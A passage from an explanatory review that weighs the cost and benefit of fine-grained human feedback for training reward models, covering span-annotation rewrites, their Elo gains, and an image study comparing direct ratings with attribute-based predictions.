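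A person chose the better answer in only one of the 10.4 pairs. For the others, a person said what was wrong with a passage, and the researchers assumed that the model's revision was better. Nobody checked each revision, and the researchers note that intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before because their style or aims are inconsistent. The pairs from one answer also share nearly all their text and reflect one annotator's opinion, so they contain much less information than the same number of pairs from different questions.

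The downsampled model, trained for 277 steps instead of 1,303, had an Elo score of 1620 instead of 1634. The additional 1,026 pairs raised the score by 14 points, far less than the experiment could distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from the content of the pairs. The annotated item is a fairer unit, and by that measure the method yields one comparison plus two sets of corrections for somewhere between one and two comparisons' worth of work. An exact gain per hour isn't available, partly because the paper lists 277 annotated answers and also 277 ordinary comparisons, although each comparison involves two answers.

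The researchers suggest that annotators could save time by marking only one or two spans, and cite the downsampled result as a sign that one might be enough. But those 277 steps came from different positions in the answers, and the rewriting model had seen all of the annotator's marks. The model trained only on the first rewritten span is closer to what they propose, and it scored 1525. That gap could also be due to chance, so marking only one or two spans needs its own test.

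### Attributes that don't help

Earlier work on images showed that finer feedback doesn't always train a better reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One reward model predicted the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the requested objects, and then combined these into a predicted rating. The direct model was more accurate for the same number of images, and its advantage was larger for the same estimated cost.

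The cost estimate assumed that every attribute takes the same time to label. When Collins and colleagues timed people comparing images, an overall preference took 52.7 seconds, while single attributes took from 12.8 seconds ("funny") to 56.1 seconds ("distorted"). All eight attributes of image quality together took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as an overall preference rather than eight times. Correcting the estimate would reduce the direct model's lead but not eliminate it, because the direct model also did better with equal numbers of images.

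AI systems supplied the attribute labels and may have judged the images differently from people, which weakens this result as evidence against human fine-grained labels. When people compared the images the two kinds of reward model picked, they preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the other's in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human ratings with a formula based on three of the attributes. The reward model that learned those three attributes separately now beat the direct one. Adding irrelevant attributes helped little, and a model trained only on the wrong attributes did much worse. Fine-grained labels can therefore be worth the time they take if the researcher knows which qualities matter, but identifying those qualities also takes work. Before collecting the labels they timed, CH-Wang and colleagues had three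 annotators explain in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 answers, then sorted the explanations into 39 reasons. The 455 seconds per item don't include this work, and the researchers expect that tasks such as tutoring or writing code would need a new list.
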